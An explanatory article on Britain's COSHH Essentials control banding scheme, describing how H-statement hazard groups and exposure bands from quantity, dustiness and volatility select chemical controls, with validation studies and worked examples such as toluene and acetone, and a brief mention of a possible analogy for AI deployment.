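# How COSHH Essentials combines chemical hazard bands with exposure bands, and whether deployment reach could do the same job for AI

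## What problem was COSHH Essentials built to solve?

COSHH Essentials is a British scheme that helps employers decide, without measuring the air, how strictly to control a chemical at work. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, launched it in 1999, mainly for small firms with no safety specialist. An employer classifies the substance by how harmful it is and the task by how much of the substance is likely to get into the air. The two classes together determine which of four kinds of protection to use. The scheme is named after the Control of Substances Hazardous to Health Regulations (COSHH), the law that requires employers to deal with such risks. A similar scheme might work for artificial intelligence, with deployment reach (how widely, and to whom, a developer makes a system available) replacing exposure. Whether it would depends largely on why the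 chemical scheme was designed this way.

*Hazard* is the capacity to cause harm, regardless of the circumstances of use. Paint thinner is as hazardous in a closed tin as it is spread across a basement floor. *Exposure* is how much of the hazard reaches the people it could harm, which for chemicals mainly means the concentration in the air they breathe. A worker who cleans the floor of a closed basement with ten litres of thinner breathes in much more of it than a decorator who rinses one brush by an open window. *Risk* is the likelihood and severity of the harm that hazard and exposure produce together, so the closed tin is hazardous but carries hardly any risk.

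An *occupational exposure limit* is the highest permitted concentration of a named substance in workplace air, averaged over eight hours or, for short peaks, fifteen minutes. Current British law calls it a "workplace exposure limit". To check the basement against a limit, someone has to sample the air and compare the result with the published figure. *Control banding* requires no air sampling. The employer reads the warning on the tin, notes that the job uses litres of thinner and that thinner evaporates fairly readily, and picks the protective measures for that combination from a short list.

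### Six hundred limits for a hundred thousand substances

HSE's *COSHH Essentials* (1999), the booklet that launched the scheme, put occupational cancer deaths in Britain at 3,000 to 12,000 a year, most of them related to hazardous substances. It also cited 200,000 cases of lower respiratory disease from a 1995 survey of self-reported work-related illness.

COSHH, which dates from 1988, replaced scattered, detailed rules with general duties on employers to assess the risk, choose controls, and keep exposure adequately low. For substances that people breathe in, exposure limits defined what counted as adequate. *Occupational Exposure Limits for Chemicals* (Topping, 2001) describes these limits as consensus figures. The Health and Safety Commission, then the body above HSE, set them after public consultation and on the advice of its Advisory Committee on Toxic Substances (ACTS), with the support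 of employers and unions.

Occupational exposure limits take time to set. *An Introduction to a UK Scheme to Help Small Firms* (Russell, Maidment and colleagues, 1998) puts their number at around 600, against more than 100,000 substances in the European inventory of commercial chemicals. *Industry's Perception and Use of Occupational Exposure Limits* (Topping, Williams and Devine, 1998) reports that HSE was proposing only 10 to 20 new or revised limits a year. At 20 new limits a year and no revisions, covering the rest of the inventory would have taken almost five thousand years. Comparing limits with substances overstates the practical gap, since the limits generally covered the most widely used substances, but no plausible budget would have closed it.

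The official code of practice advised employers to work out in-house standards for substances without an exposure limit. *History and Evolution of Control Banding* (Zalk and Nelson, 2008) reports the industry's view that nobody, including government, could follow this advice, because deriving a limit is technically complex, the toxicological data and experts were lacking, and there were too many substances. Even when a limit has been published, checking against it takes equipment and skill that many small firms do not have, and a firm whose air fails the test still has to find out how to fix the problem.

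### What small firms knew

HSE paid a market research company, Research International, to find out whether small firms used the limits that did exist. Interviewers telephoned the managers responsible for health and safety at 1,000 establishments, 400 from trades with some use of chemicals and 600 from trades with daily use. Two occupational hygienists and two factory inspectors had sorted the trades beforehand, excluding some, such as babysitters and musicians. Firms of ten people or fewer made up 75% of the first group and 57% of the second, which is close to the profile of British industry. The interviewers also spoke to 150 trade union safety representatives, most of them at much larger workplaces. They asked open questions and raised the law only after asking where a firm got its information, so that respondents could not pick up the right answer from the wording.

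| What Topping and colleagues found | Trades with some chemical use | Trades with daily use |
|---|---|---|
| Knew of no legal requirements for work with chemicals | 65% | 53% |
| Said, unprompted, that they understood the term "occupational exposure limit" | 45% | 53% |
| Had any real understanding of such limits | 19% | 32% |

One of the tests shows the gap between the second row and the third clearly. Interviewers read ten statements about exposure limits, two of them bogus, to everyone who claimed to know of the limits, and asked them to score out of ten how strongly they associated each statement with the term. Managers in the first group gave 7.6 to the bogus statement that a limit marks the level at which there may be "potential casualties", and 7.3 to the correct statement that it is a legal limit. Only five people in that group could explain the difference between the two types of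 limit then in British law. Among establishments with ten employees or fewer, only one in ten monitored the air.

Most of these managers were nevertheless doing something to protect their staff. About two-thirds went by common sense, and those who looked anything up relied mostly on their suppliers. The managers chose masks and gloves as readily as ventilation or a process change, and rarely thought of replacing the substance, but COSHH requires employers to consider substitution first, then engineering controls, and protective equipment last.

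The response rate was 16%, or 1,000 interviews from 6,200 names, which Topping and colleagues call normal for telephone research. They checked that the sample matched the original list by size and industry, but they concede that managers who knew nothing about limits were more likely to decline, which would make the results look better than the reality. The interviews also recorded only what managers said they did, with no check on whether it worked. HSE had a stake in the findings, since it commissioned the survey, wrote it up and presented its remedy in the next paper of the same journal, but figures this low are hard to interpret differently.

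### The design

HSE and ACTS settled on four criteria for a remedy. The advice had to be of practical help to small and medium-sized firms, make the best use of whatever hazard information was available, be easy to use and understand, and be easy to obtain. One option, publishing guidance on setting in-house limits, met almost none of these criteria, because a manager who has never heard of the existing limits will not derive a new one and then work out which controls, such as a fan and a hood, would meet it. ACTS agreed that firms needed good-practice advice on controls and a way of choosing among them.

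The scheme therefore starts from the standard warning phrases that suppliers already had to state on the safety data sheet, the document that goes out with a hazardous chemical. The survey had shown that small firms relied on suppliers far more than on any other outside source. Someone still had to do the toxicology, but small firms no longer had to do it themselves, because the designers had used exposure limits in building the scheme. Russell and colleagues explain that the designers reasoned by analogy. If substances with a certain kind of toxicity have limits in a certain range, another substance with the same warning phrase probably needs an airborne concentration in about the same range.

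Zalk and Nelson trace this way of grouping substances to the drug industry of the late 1980s and early 1990s, where companies had to protect staff from potent new compounds with very little toxicological data. The companies modelled their approach on the four biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. In 1992 Chris Money published a scheme for chemical plants that matched four grades of cancer-causing potential with four grades of control, from basic good practice up to automated handling. The Chemical Industries Association, a British trade body, then tied the standard warning phrases to bands of acceptable concentration. These schemes based controls more or less directly on toxicity. According to Zalk and Nelson, no such model had yet included the likelihood of exposure, and HSE played the pivotal part in adding it, using the quantity of material in use and its tendency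 to become airborne. HSE also designed its scheme for small firms and added the control advice itself.

An ACTS working party of eight did the work. Two members represented the Trades Union Congress, two represented the Confederation of British Industry, and four were independents, although three of those four worked for chemical or drug companies. Money, by then at Exxon Chemical, was one of those three. The group knew that employers would ignore a scheme that demanded expensive and unnecessary controls, and that a lax scheme would leave workers unprotected. It chose to err on the side of caution.

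### From booklet to website

HSE staff set out the scheme in a group of papers in the *Annals of Occupational Hygiene* in 1998. Brooke's paper covered the toxicology and Maidment's covered exposure. The booklet, HSG193, followed in 1999 and was sold in a pack with sixty control guidance sheets. Each sheet briefly described and illustrated good practice for a common task, such as mixing, weighing or emptying a drum.

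A free online version opened on 30 April 2002, with the same assessment method. Topping, in *COSHH Essentials*, a set of slides from later that year, reports 25,557 completed assessments and a telephone survey of 500 purchasers of the paper pack, in which 80% had used it and 75% had taken action. The survey results are encouraging, but people who had paid for a guide to COSHH were a different population from the managers who could not name a single legal requirement.

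The biggest revision since then was to the labels. The original scheme used European risk phrases, such as R37 for a chemical that irritates the respiratory system. New rules on classification and labelling replaced these with hazard statements, or H-statements, from an internationally harmonised system. The nearest equivalent of R37 is H335. Cleaning Matters' *New COSHH essentials e-tool launched* (2015) reported an online tool with H-statements in June 2015, and HSE's *COSHH essentials* technical guide now uses them to describe the whole method. However, in a thread that Bill6152 (2024) opened on a forum for safety practitioners, one user complained that the tool still listed the old risk phrases.

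The scheme remains in use in 2026. As of June, HSE's *COSHH essentials* page offers generic guidance sheets and "direct advice sheets" for particular industries. It is unconfirmed whether the online tool still runs in late 2026. HSE's *COSHH Essentials* page still directed users to it in September 2025, and the tool's own page, HSE's *COSHH e-tool*, still offered to take them through an assessment that November.

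### Legal standing and scope

COSHH Essentials is guidance, so employers do not have to follow it. One who does "will normally be doing enough to comply with the law", according to HSE's booklet, but following it does not guarantee compliance. The regulations require a "suitable and sufficient" risk assessment, and Russell and colleagues state that using the scheme does not in itself amount to one. The employer still has to consider whether the recommended controls suit the workplace, whether the air needs monitoring, and whether staff need health checks. HSE's *Frequently asked questions*, dated August 2025, likewise tells employers to check that the sheets fully describe the task, and to think again if they do not. The employer keeps this duty even when a supplier or trade association has done the sorting.

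HSE's *COSHH essentials* circular, issued to its inspectors in August 1999, told them to recommend the pack strongly to firms in difficulty and allowed them to use it as a benchmark for adequate control. If they found inadequate control at a firm that had followed the guidance, they were still to consider enforcement, while taking the firm's efforts into account. The scheme does not replace exposure limits where they exist.

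Most of the gaps in its scope come from its reliance on suppliers' labels. Pesticides and medicines, including veterinary ones, fall under other laws and did not carry the phrases the scheme needs. Substances such as wood dust and welding fume are produced during the work, so no supplier has classified them. The scheme also excludes gases and liquids above their boiling point, because it estimates how readily a solid or liquid gets into the air, and these are already there. Lead and asbestos have their own regulations, and the 1999 booklet also excluded biological agents, natural hazards such as grain dust, and all fire and pollution hazards.

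HSE has since filled some of these gaps with guidance sheets for particular trades. In October 2003 it added 70 sheets, including some for bakeries and woodworking, according to FMLink's *UK HSE launches online guidance for handling chemicals in the workplace* (2003). HSE now counts wood dust, flour dust and some soldering fumes as covered, but other process dusts are still not covered. A joiner can go straight to the woodworking sheets without assigning the dust to bands.

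The 1999 booklet includes a worked example in which an imaginary lacquer manufacturer buys a liquid called citox in drums and mixes it into resin. The firm first looks up the warning phrases on the safety data sheet, which place citox in the middle of five hazard groups and also in a separate group for harm to skin and eyes. It then records that each batch uses 50 to 100 litres, a medium amount, and compares the boiling point with the working temperature to judge how readily the liquid evaporates. Amount and volatility together give an exposure predictor band. The hazard group and this band determine which of four control approaches to use: general ventilation, engineering control such as local extraction, containment, or specialist advice. Finally, the firm picks the guidance sheets for its tasks, puts the controls in place, and sets a date to review them.

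## How do hazard statements put a substance into a hazard group?

To find a substance's hazard group, an employer takes the H-statements from its safety data sheet and looks them up in a fixed list. HSE assigns each H-statement about health to one of five groups, from A (the mildest) to E. Statements numbered in the 200s concern fire and explosion and those in the 400s concern the environment, so the employer ignores both.

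Groups A to D each have a target range of airborne concentrations that HSE judges to be adequate control for the substances in that group. The figures are averages over an eight-hour day, in milligrams of dust per cubic metre of air (mg/m³) or parts of vapour per million parts of air (ppm). The designers used them to work out which controls each group needs, but employers never have to use them.

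| Hazard group | Target for dust (mg/m³) | Target for vapour (ppm) | H-statements | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 10 | 50 to 500 | H304, H315, H319, H336, EUH066 | H315, "Causes skin irritation" |
| B | 0.1 to 1 | 5 to 50 | H302, H312, H332, H371 | H332, "Harmful if inhaled" |
| C | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.5 to 5 | H301, H311, H314, H317, H318, H331, H335, H370, H373, EUH071 | H331, "Toxic if inhaled" |
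| D | below 0.01 | below 0.5 | H300, H310, H330, H351, H360, H361, H362, H372 | H330, "Fatal if inhaled" |
| E | none | none | H334, H340, H341, H350, EUH070 | H350, "May cause cancer" |

Each group from B to D is ten times stricter than the one before it. HSE also advises that exposure to any substance should not exceed the top of group A, which is 10 mg/m³ for a dust or 500 ppm for a vapour, apart from occasional peaks.

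Much of the list follows the label's wording. "Harmful", "toxic" and "fatal" correspond to groups B, C and D, whether the substance is inhaled, swallowed or absorbed through the skin. A powder labelled toxic if swallowed therefore gets a strict target for its concentration in the air, presumably because it may also be toxic if inhaled.

Many substances have several H-statements. The most severe one determines the substance's hazard group, as Scheffers, Doornaert and colleagues (2016) explain in *On the Strength and Validity of Hazard Banding*. The number of statements does not affect the group, so a substance with six statements, all from group C, is still in group C.

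The words on the label depend on animal tests. For a vapour, the supplier chooses between "harmful", "toxic" and "fatal" according to the LC50, the concentration that kills half of a group of rats in four hours. The law sets the cut-offs, which changed when H-statements replaced the old risk phrases. *Margins of Safety Provided by COSHH Essentials* (Jones and Nicas, 2006) lists both sets. Under the old cut-offs, a vapour with an LC50 of 1 milligram per litre counted as "toxic" and went into group C. The new cut-off for "fatal" is 2 milligrams per litre, so the same vapour now goes into group D, even though the data on its toxicity haven't changed.

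### Group E and its border with D

Most poisons do no harm below a threshold dose, so HSE can set a target below that threshold. It sets no target for group E because it considers current knowledge insufficient to identify with confidence a level without significant risk of genetic damage, the cancers that arise from it, or respiratory sensitisation (an allergy of the airways that can cause asthma). A safe level may exist, but without a reliable figure for it, every task with a group E substance goes to specialist advice.

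H341, "Suspected of causing genetic defects", puts a substance in group E, while H351, for suspected carcinogens, puts it in D, even though most people would fear cancer at least as much. The difference makes sense if what matters is how the substance does its harm. A suspected mutagen, if the suspicion is correct, damages genes, and that kind of harm has no known threshold. A suspected carcinogen may cause tumours in some other way, for example by irritating a tissue for years, and then a threshold is plausible. A carcinogen that also damages genes should carry H341 as well, which moves it to E, but this depends on somebody having tested it for genetic damage.

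HSE does not state this reasoning explicitly, and its list does not always follow it. Group E includes H350, "May cause cancer", regardless of how the substance causes cancer. It also includes EUH070, "Toxic by eye contact", which does not involve genes or airways.

Other schemes group some hazard statements differently. Scheffers and colleagues compared HSE's groups with three other five-band schemes: IFA, from the German accident insurers' research institute; EMKG, from Germany's federal institute for occupational safety; and an in-house scheme at Solvay, a chemical company. All three put H341 and H351 in the same band, which is the fourth in IFA and Solvay and the third in EMKG. H335, for substances that irritate the airways, is in the first band in EMKG, the second in IFA, and the third in Solvay and HSE.

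*A control banding method for chemical risk assessment in occupational settings* describes a French scheme that reserves the most severe band for substances with lethal acute toxicity. It also notes that no reference method exists for matching H-statements to bands. Experts assign the groups by judgement, and in HSE's scheme a disagreement of one band changes the target by a factor of ten.

### Skin contact and mixtures

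A target for the concentration of a substance in air does not protect a worker who touches it, so HSE also puts a substance in group S if an H-statement concerns irritation, burns or allergy from direct contact, or poisoning through the skin. For example, a corrosive liquid with H314 (causes severe burns and eye damage) is in groups C and S. The employer follows the guidance for group C and separate sheets on gloves and other protective equipment.

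HSE sets cut-offs for mixtures that the user makes. Any amount of a group E ingredient puts the whole mixture in E, and any amount of a group S ingredient adds S. A group D or C ingredient counts only at 0.05% or more, and a group B ingredient only at 10% or more. All other mixtures are in A. HSE makes an exception for H334, the statement for substances that can cause asthma. If a mixture contains between 0.1% and 0.5% of such an ingredient, the employer uses a separate table with milder controls, because HSE considers the ordinary rules too cautious at those concentrations.

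### A worked example: toluene

Toluene is a common solvent in paints, glues and thinners. Its official classification in Britain and the European Union has six H-statements:

| H-statement | Meaning | Group |
|---|---|---|
| H225 | Highly flammable liquid and vapour | none |
| H304 | May be fatal if swallowed and enters airways | A |
| H315 | Causes skin irritation | A and S |
| H336 | May cause drowsiness or dizziness | A |
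| H373 | May cause damage to organs through prolonged or repeated exposure | C |
| H361d | Suspected of damaging the unborn child | D |

Toluene goes into hazard group D because of H361d, and also into group S because it irritates the skin. Its target airborne concentration is below 0.5 ppm, although its legal limit in Britain is 50 ppm. Without H361d, H373 would put it in group C, with a target of up to 5 ppm. Without either statement, it would be in group A, with a target of up to 500 ppm.

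One suspected harm thus makes the target ten times stricter, whether or not anyone in the workshop could be pregnant. Toluene would stay in group D even if the evidence against it were stronger, because HSE also puts H360, "May damage fertility or the unborn child", in that group.

### Do the target ranges protect health?

In 1998, Brooke compared the target ranges with health-based exposure limits, which are meant to reflect only toxicology, not cost or technical difficulty. Jones and Nicas report that only two of the 111 substances had a limit below the target range for their hazard group. The other 109 had limits within or above the range.

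This is a good result, but the test was not very demanding. If a substance's limit was near the bottom of its range, a firm could meet the target and still have exposures several times the limit. A group D substance could not fail, because its range has no lower end. The designers had also used exposure limits to guide how they built the scheme, so some agreement was to be expected.

Jones and Nicas object to using exposure limits as the benchmark. They argue that even limits described as health-based reflect what industry can achieve. They cite a 1990 analysis by Roach and Rappaport, who found that the American limits for 1976 matched the concentrations measured in workplaces better than the concentrations that caused no harm. If Jones and Nicas are right, Brooke's result may show that the scheme reproduces existing practice, whether or not that practice keeps workers healthy.

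Their own test compares the target directly with the toxicology. They take the lowest concentration that could have given a vapour its label, convert it to an eight-hour average, and divide it by the top of the target range. The result is the smallest safety margin that the group allows. For example, the old phrase for "harmful" vapours began at an LC50 (the concentration that kills half the rats) of 2 milligrams per litre over four hours. The eight-hour equivalent is 1 milligram per litre, or about 240 ppm for a substance with a molecular weight of 100. The top of group B is 50 ppm, so the smallest margin is about 5.

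The result was worse for repeated exposure. For vapours in group C with molecular weights above 100, the smallest margin was below 1, so the scheme could have allowed workers to breathe more than the amount that harmed rats in a 90-day study.

H-statements have improved these figures. Jones and Nicas also tested the Chemical Control Toolkit, the International Labour Organization's version of the scheme, which has the same target ranges but could already use the harmonised classes. HSE now groups the corresponding H-statements as the Toolkit does. With the new cut-offs, the "harmful" vapour in the example has a margin of about 24, but for repeated exposure in group C, the smallest margin is still below 10 for all but the lightest vapours.

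Dusts have much larger margins, above 100 in groups A to C, because their targets are far stricter by weight. For example, 0.5 ppm of toluene is about 1.9 mg/m³, almost 200 times the ceiling for a dust in group D.

These margins are worst cases, which assume the most toxic substance that the label allows and an air concentration at the top of the range. Most substances have a wider margin. Jones and Nicas also concede that margins of this size were typical of British exposure limits in the early 1990s. But the margins are small compared with the factor of 10,000 that they say the US Environmental Protection Agency's method would apply to the same kind of 90-day study to protect the general public.

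Scheffers and colleagues repeated the comparison with exposure limits for 229 substances and got a much less favourable result for vapours than Brooke had. The limit was below the target range for 62% of the vapours in group A, 25% in B and 19% in C. For dusts, the share was under 10%. Limits within a single group typically varied by a factor of 100 for dusts and 1,000 for vapours, although each target range covers only a factor of 10.

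The choice of limits explains some of the gap between the two studies. Where sources disagreed, Scheffers and colleagues used the lowest limit, and 60% of their limits were no-effect levels from registration files under European chemicals law. Several of the researchers worked for Solvay, whose scheme ranked first for vapours and joint first for dusts. However, a larger set of 850 substances, with limits from nine bodies, supports HSE's ranges. The ranges for dusts therefore look sound, but whether those for vapours do, especially in group A, depends on whose limits one trusts.

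The labels are only a rough guide to potency. *Advancing quantitative hazard banding using expanded probabilistic reference doses* ranked substances by an estimate of the daily dose unlikely to do harm, split them into fifths, and compared the result with the H-statements of 2,719 substances. The most hazardous fifth contained 54% of the substances labelled "fatal if inhaled", 39% of those labelled "toxic" and 29% of those labelled "harmful". If the labels were unrelated to potency, each figure would be about 20%. The share falls as the labels become less severe, but a "harmful" label does little to rule out a very potent substance. Some mismatch is inevitable because these three labels describe a single exposure, while the estimate is for daily intake.

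### No lower end to group D

Toluene shares group D with hydrogen cyanide, which is fatal if inhaled. For both, the target is simply "below 0.5 ppm".

Jones and Nicas could not calculate a smallest margin for group D, because the label "fatal" has no lower LC50 cut-off and the margin shrinks as potency rises. By their method, a vapour with a molecular weight of 100 and an LC50 of 2 milligrams per litre, which only just counts as fatal, has a margin of about 490 at 0.5 ppm. A vapour a hundred times more potent has the same label and target, but a margin of about 5. It stays in group D because HSE reserves group E mainly for harm without a known threshold.

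Among the other schemes, IFA deals with this by putting the "fatal" statements in its top band. Solvay instead sets a lower limit for its fourth band, at 0.05 ppm for vapours, and adds a fifth band from 0.005 to 0.05 ppm. The extra band is useful only if the toxicology is good enough to tell these substances apart, and an H-statement alone does not provide that detail.

### Substances that nobody has tested

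A safety data sheet may have no health statements because tests found nothing or because nobody tested the substance. COSHH Essentials puts both kinds of substance in group A, which, as Jones and Nicas note, covers every substance for which no other classification is appropriate. An untested powder therefore gets the same target as one that has passed every test.

Partly tested substances are harder to notice, because their labels are not empty. If a supplier has data on acute poisoning but none on cancer or fertility, the label may have only H302, "Harmful if swallowed", so the employer will put the substance in group B.

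Some schemes do not treat a substance as low-hazard just because it has no hazard statements (H-statements). IFA reserves its lowest band for substances that experience has shown to be harmless, such as water and sugar, and only four of the 229 substances in the comparison qualified. The French method does not cover powders without H-statements.

The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the American research agency for workplace safety, went further in its 2019 guidance on occupational exposure banding, which has three tiers that require different evidence. *The Banding Marches On* (The Synergist, 2014) explains that the first tier uses hazard codes and categories from the harmonised labelling system, much as HSE does, so this tier has the same limitation.

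In the second tier, the assessor looks past the label to the toxicological findings and assesses each type of harm separately. *Tier 2 Resources*, from NIOSH's parent agency, the CDC, ranks the sources to consult. For cancer, the top-ranked sources include the US National Toxicology Program, the Environmental Protection Agency and the International Agency for Research on Cancer. The third tier relies on expert judgement. The result is a range of concentrations expected to protect workers, and The Synergist's *Banding Together* stresses that it does not replace an existing exposure limit.

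The second tier shows assessors where data are missing. An assessor who looks for cancer data and finds none knows that the cancer risk is unknown, whereas an employer who reads only the label does not. But the assessor can only collect existing studies, and has to be able to interpret them. Occupational Health & Safety's *A Framework for Hazard Banding* (2017), reporting on the draft guidance, says that NIOSH introduced the tiers because hazard banding required so much technical expertise. The small firms for which HSE designed COSHH Essentials could manage the first tier, which does not show them what data are missing, but few could manage the second.

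## How do quantity, dustiness and volatility set the exposure band?

The hazard group comes from the label, but the exposure predictor band (EP band) depends on how much of the substance the task uses and how dusty the solid or volatile the liquid is. The four bands run from EP1 (least exposure) to EP4 (most).

HSE sorts amounts by unit. Grams or millilitres are a small amount, kilograms or litres a medium amount, and tonnes or cubic metres a large amount. These classes are wide, so a task that uses 2 litres of solvent and one that uses 900 litres both count as medium.

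The employer judges dustiness by looking at the material, a method HSE describes as subjective. Pellets that do not break up have low dustiness, granular or crystalline solids have medium dustiness, and fine solids and light powders have high dustiness. *A control banding method for chemical risk assessment in occupational settings*, which describes the French scheme, uses nearly the same three grades. It lists crystallised sugar as medium and powdered sugar, flour and plaster as high.

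For solids, the bands are:

| Amount | Low dustiness | Medium dustiness | High dustiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grams | EP1 | EP1 | EP2 |
| Kilograms | EP2 | EP3 | EP3 |
| Tonnes | EP2 | EP4 | EP4 |

For liquids, they are:

| Amount | Low volatility | Medium volatility | High volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millilitres | EP1 | EP2 | EP2 |
| Litres | EP2 | EP3 | EP3 |
| Cubic metres | EP2 | EP3 | EP4 |

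A substance with low dustiness or volatility never goes above EP2, even when the task uses tonnes of it. The difference between medium and high matters much less, because it changes the band only for solids used in grams and liquids used in cubic metres.

Dustiness depends on the form of the product as well as on the substance, so a firm can sometimes lower the exposure band by buying the same substance in a less dusty form. A plant that tips tonnes of fine powder into a mixer is in EP4, but it would drop to EP2 if it could buy hard pellets instead.

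### Why only two factors?

The ACTS working party had little research to draw on and filled in both tables by professional judgement. Zalk and Nelson cite Burstyn and Teschke's review of studies on what determines workplace exposure. Those studies covered tasks, equipment, environmental conditions and existing controls, but paid little attention to the amount of product in use and even less to its physical characteristics, the two factors HSE used for its exposure axis.

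The two factors do have the practical advantage that a manager can find out both without instruments. Zalk and Nelson report that Maidment, in *Occupational Hygiene Considerations in the Development of a Structured Approach* (1998), stressed that the scheme should have few factors, because each addition makes it more complex and harder for non-experts to use. They add that he weighed this simplicity against the information needed to predict an adequate control.

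Each table above has nine cells. A third factor with three grades would raise that to 27, and a fourth to 81, before the employer brings in the hazard group. Software can handle that many combinations easily, but HSE first published the scheme as a printed booklet.

### How to grade volatility

HSE gives more than one way to grade a liquid. At room temperature, the employer needs only the boiling point:

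- high volatility: 50 °C or below
- medium volatility: between 50 and 150 °C
- low volatility: above 150 °C

A liquid evaporates more readily when it is warm, so these cut-offs do not work for a heated bath or a chilled tank. For those, HSE provides a rule that uses the process temperature (PT), in degrees Celsius:

- high volatility: boiling point at or below 2 × PT + 10
- medium volatility: boiling point between the two limits
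- low volatility: boiling point at or above 5 × PT + 50

Toluene, for example, boils at 111 °C, so it has medium volatility at room temperature. In a bath at 60 °C, a liquid has high volatility if it boils below 2 × 60 + 10 = 130 °C, so toluene's volatility is high.

Both of these rules use the boiling point as a stand-in for vapour pressure, which is the pressure that a liquid's vapour exerts in a closed container once evaporation and condensation balance. The higher the vapour pressure, the more vapour the air can hold. HSE classes a liquid as low volatility if its vapour pressure is below 500 pascals (Pa) and high volatility if it is above 25,000 Pa. A liquid boils when its vapour pressure reaches the pressure of the surrounding air, and normal atmospheric pressure is 101,325 Pa.

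If the employer knows the boiling point but not the vapour pressure, HSE supplies a formula:

ln P = −10.6 × (Tbp/T − 1)

Here P is the vapour pressure in atmospheres, Tbp is the boiling point, T is the process temperature, and ln is the natural logarithm. Both temperatures are in kelvin (approximately degrees Celsius plus 273).

The formula combines two results from physical chemistry. The Clausius–Clapeyron equation gives a liquid's vapour pressure at any temperature if one knows the heat needed to evaporate it. Trouton's rule estimates that heat, in joules per mole, as roughly 88 times the boiling point in kelvin for many liquids. Dividing 88 by the gas constant, 8.314, gives the 10.6 in the formula. At the boiling point, T equals Tbp, so the bracket is zero and P is 1 atmosphere, as it should be.

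The same formula can convert a vapour pressure from one temperature to another. Suppose a safety data sheet gives a solvent's vapour pressure as 12,000 Pa at 20 °C, which is medium volatility, but the firm uses the solvent at 40 °C. Putting 12,000 Pa and 20 °C into the formula gives a notional boiling point of about 79 °C. Putting in that boiling point and 40 °C then gives a vapour pressure of about 27,000 Pa, which is high volatility.

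The formula is approximate, since Trouton's rule fits some liquids better than others. HSE accepts this because the scheme as a whole errs on the side of caution.

### Acetone, medium or high?

The three tests can give different results. Acetone, a common solvent in paint removers and cleaning fluids, boils at 56 °C. HSE assumes a room temperature of 25 °C unless the employer enters a different one.

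| Test | Calculation for acetone | Volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Room-temperature cut-offs | 56 °C is between 50 and 150 °C | Medium |
| Process-temperature rule at 25 °C | 56 °C is below 2 × 25 + 10 = 60 °C | High |
| Vapour pressure from the formula at 25 °C | about 33,600 Pa, which is above 25,000 Pa | High |

For the last row, the boiling point is 329 K and the process temperature is 298 K. Their ratio is 1.104, so ln P is −10.6 × 0.104, or about −1.10. P is therefore about 0.332 atmospheres, or 33,600 Pa.

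The first two tests differ because they assume different room temperatures. At a process temperature of 20 °C, the process-temperature rule gives limits of 50 and 150 °C, the same as the fixed cut-offs. At 25 °C, HSE's default, it gives 60 and 175 °C. Even at 20 °C, the formula would put acetone just above 25,000 Pa, at about 27,500 Pa.

A workshop that uses litres of acetone needs different controls depending on whether it counts acetone's volatility as medium or high. Acetone is in hazard group A because its health H-statements cover eye irritation, drowsiness and dry skin. The table for liquids puts litres of acetone in EP3 at either volatility, and the scheme originally recommended general ventilation (CA1) for group A liquids in EP3. Later validation tests found that this was not enough for litres of a highly volatile liquid, so HSE made an exception for that combination, which now needs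 an engineering control (CA2), such as local extraction. The workshop can still rely on general ventilation if it counts acetone's volatility as medium.

On a strict reading, acetone at room temperature has medium volatility, because HSE intends the process-temperature rule for heated or cooled work. But HSE also presents the vapour-pressure bands as the values the scheme uses, and under those acetone has high volatility. Treating it as high would be more cautious, especially since HSE added the exception after tests showed that general ventilation was too weak.

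Like acetone, any liquid that boils between 50 and 60 °C has medium volatility at 25 °C by the fixed cut-offs and high volatility by the other two tests. For liquids that boil between 150 and about 174 °C, the same mismatch changes the EP band. For example, a liquid that boils at 160 °C has low volatility by the fixed cut-offs, so a task using litres of it is in EP2. Its calculated vapour pressure is about 830 Pa, which is medium volatility and puts the task in EP3. If the liquid is in hazard group B, moving from EP2 to EP3 raises the recommended control from CA1 to CA2.

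Above roughly 30 °C, the boiling-point rule is always at least as strict as the vapour-pressure bands, and the difference grows as the process gets hotter. Under this rule, toluene at 60 °C has high volatility, but the formula gives a vapour pressure of only about 20,000 Pa, which is medium.

### Sprays, gases and mixtures

Volatility predicts how much vapour a liquid gives off, but a liquid can also get into the air as droplets. Oil with almost no vapour pressure forms a mist when fast-moving machinery throws it about. The table puts litres of such an oil in EP2, whether it is being thrown about or sitting in an open tray. HSE warns that droplets significantly increase the potential for exposure, and it lists spraying, printing, electroplating that gives off gas, and the condensation of hot vapour as other sources. It has guidance sheets for some of these tasks, and for the rest it advises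 employers to count the whole amount in use and choose a stricter control than the scheme indicates.

The French method instead makes the type of process a separate factor, with four grades from enclosed to "dispersive". In its worked example, builders filled gaps in insulation boards with 7 litres a day of expanding foam from aerosol cans. The foam was in the lowest class for getting into the air, but the process was in the highest grade. The employer has to answer one more question, which lets the method distinguish a spray from a liquid in a tray.

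The scheme excludes gases, which HSE defines as anything that boils below 20 °C or has a vapour pressure above 1 atmosphere. The propellant in a hand-held spray can is a gas and would otherwise halt the assessment, so HSE ignores it and uses the lowest boiling point among the other ingredients. HSE counts one can as a small amount and several cans, as an artist might use, as a medium amount. The French method covers gases and puts them all in its highest class for physical state.

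Some other materials do not fit neatly into either table:

- **Powder mixed into a liquid.** The employer assesses the powder and the liquid separately while workers transfer them to the mixing container. Once the powder is in the liquid, its dustiness no longer matters.
- **Solids in water.** HSE treats these mixtures as liquids of low volatility, even though water boils at 100 °C and would normally be medium.
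- **Solids that evaporate.** Naphthalene and iodine give off vapour as well as dust, so the employer works out the control for each and uses the stricter one.

### Tasks under 15 minutes

Neither table includes time, so a worker who handles a solvent for ten minutes is in the same EP band as one who handles it all day. HSE left duration out of the basic scheme but later added a simple adjustment to the online tool. If a task takes less than 15 minutes a day in total, the control approach drops by one step, from containment (CA3) to engineering control (CA2), or from engineering control to general ventilation (CA1). Tasks that need specialist advice (CA4) still need it.

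HSE assumes that each step up in control reduces exposure at least tenfold, so going down a step could raise it tenfold. Suppose a worker is then exposed to ten times the eight-hour limit for 30 minutes, twice the permitted time, and has no further exposure that day. The total equals 300 minutes at the limit, which is less than the 480 minutes in an eight-hour day. For the permitted 15 minutes, the total equals 150 minutes at the limit, or about 31% of the day's allowance.

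This leaves a fair amount of room for error, but the calculation depends on assumptions that may not hold. It assumes that removing a step raises exposure tenfold. Because each step gives *at least* tenfold protection, the rise could be larger. If exposure rose by more than 32 times, even 15 minutes would exceed the whole day's allowance. The calculation also assumes that the worker has no other exposure. Four 14-minute jobs with the same solvent add up to 56 minutes, which at ten times the limit is equivalent to 560 minutes at the limit. An employer who assessed each job on its own would apply the reduction four times and exceed the limit.

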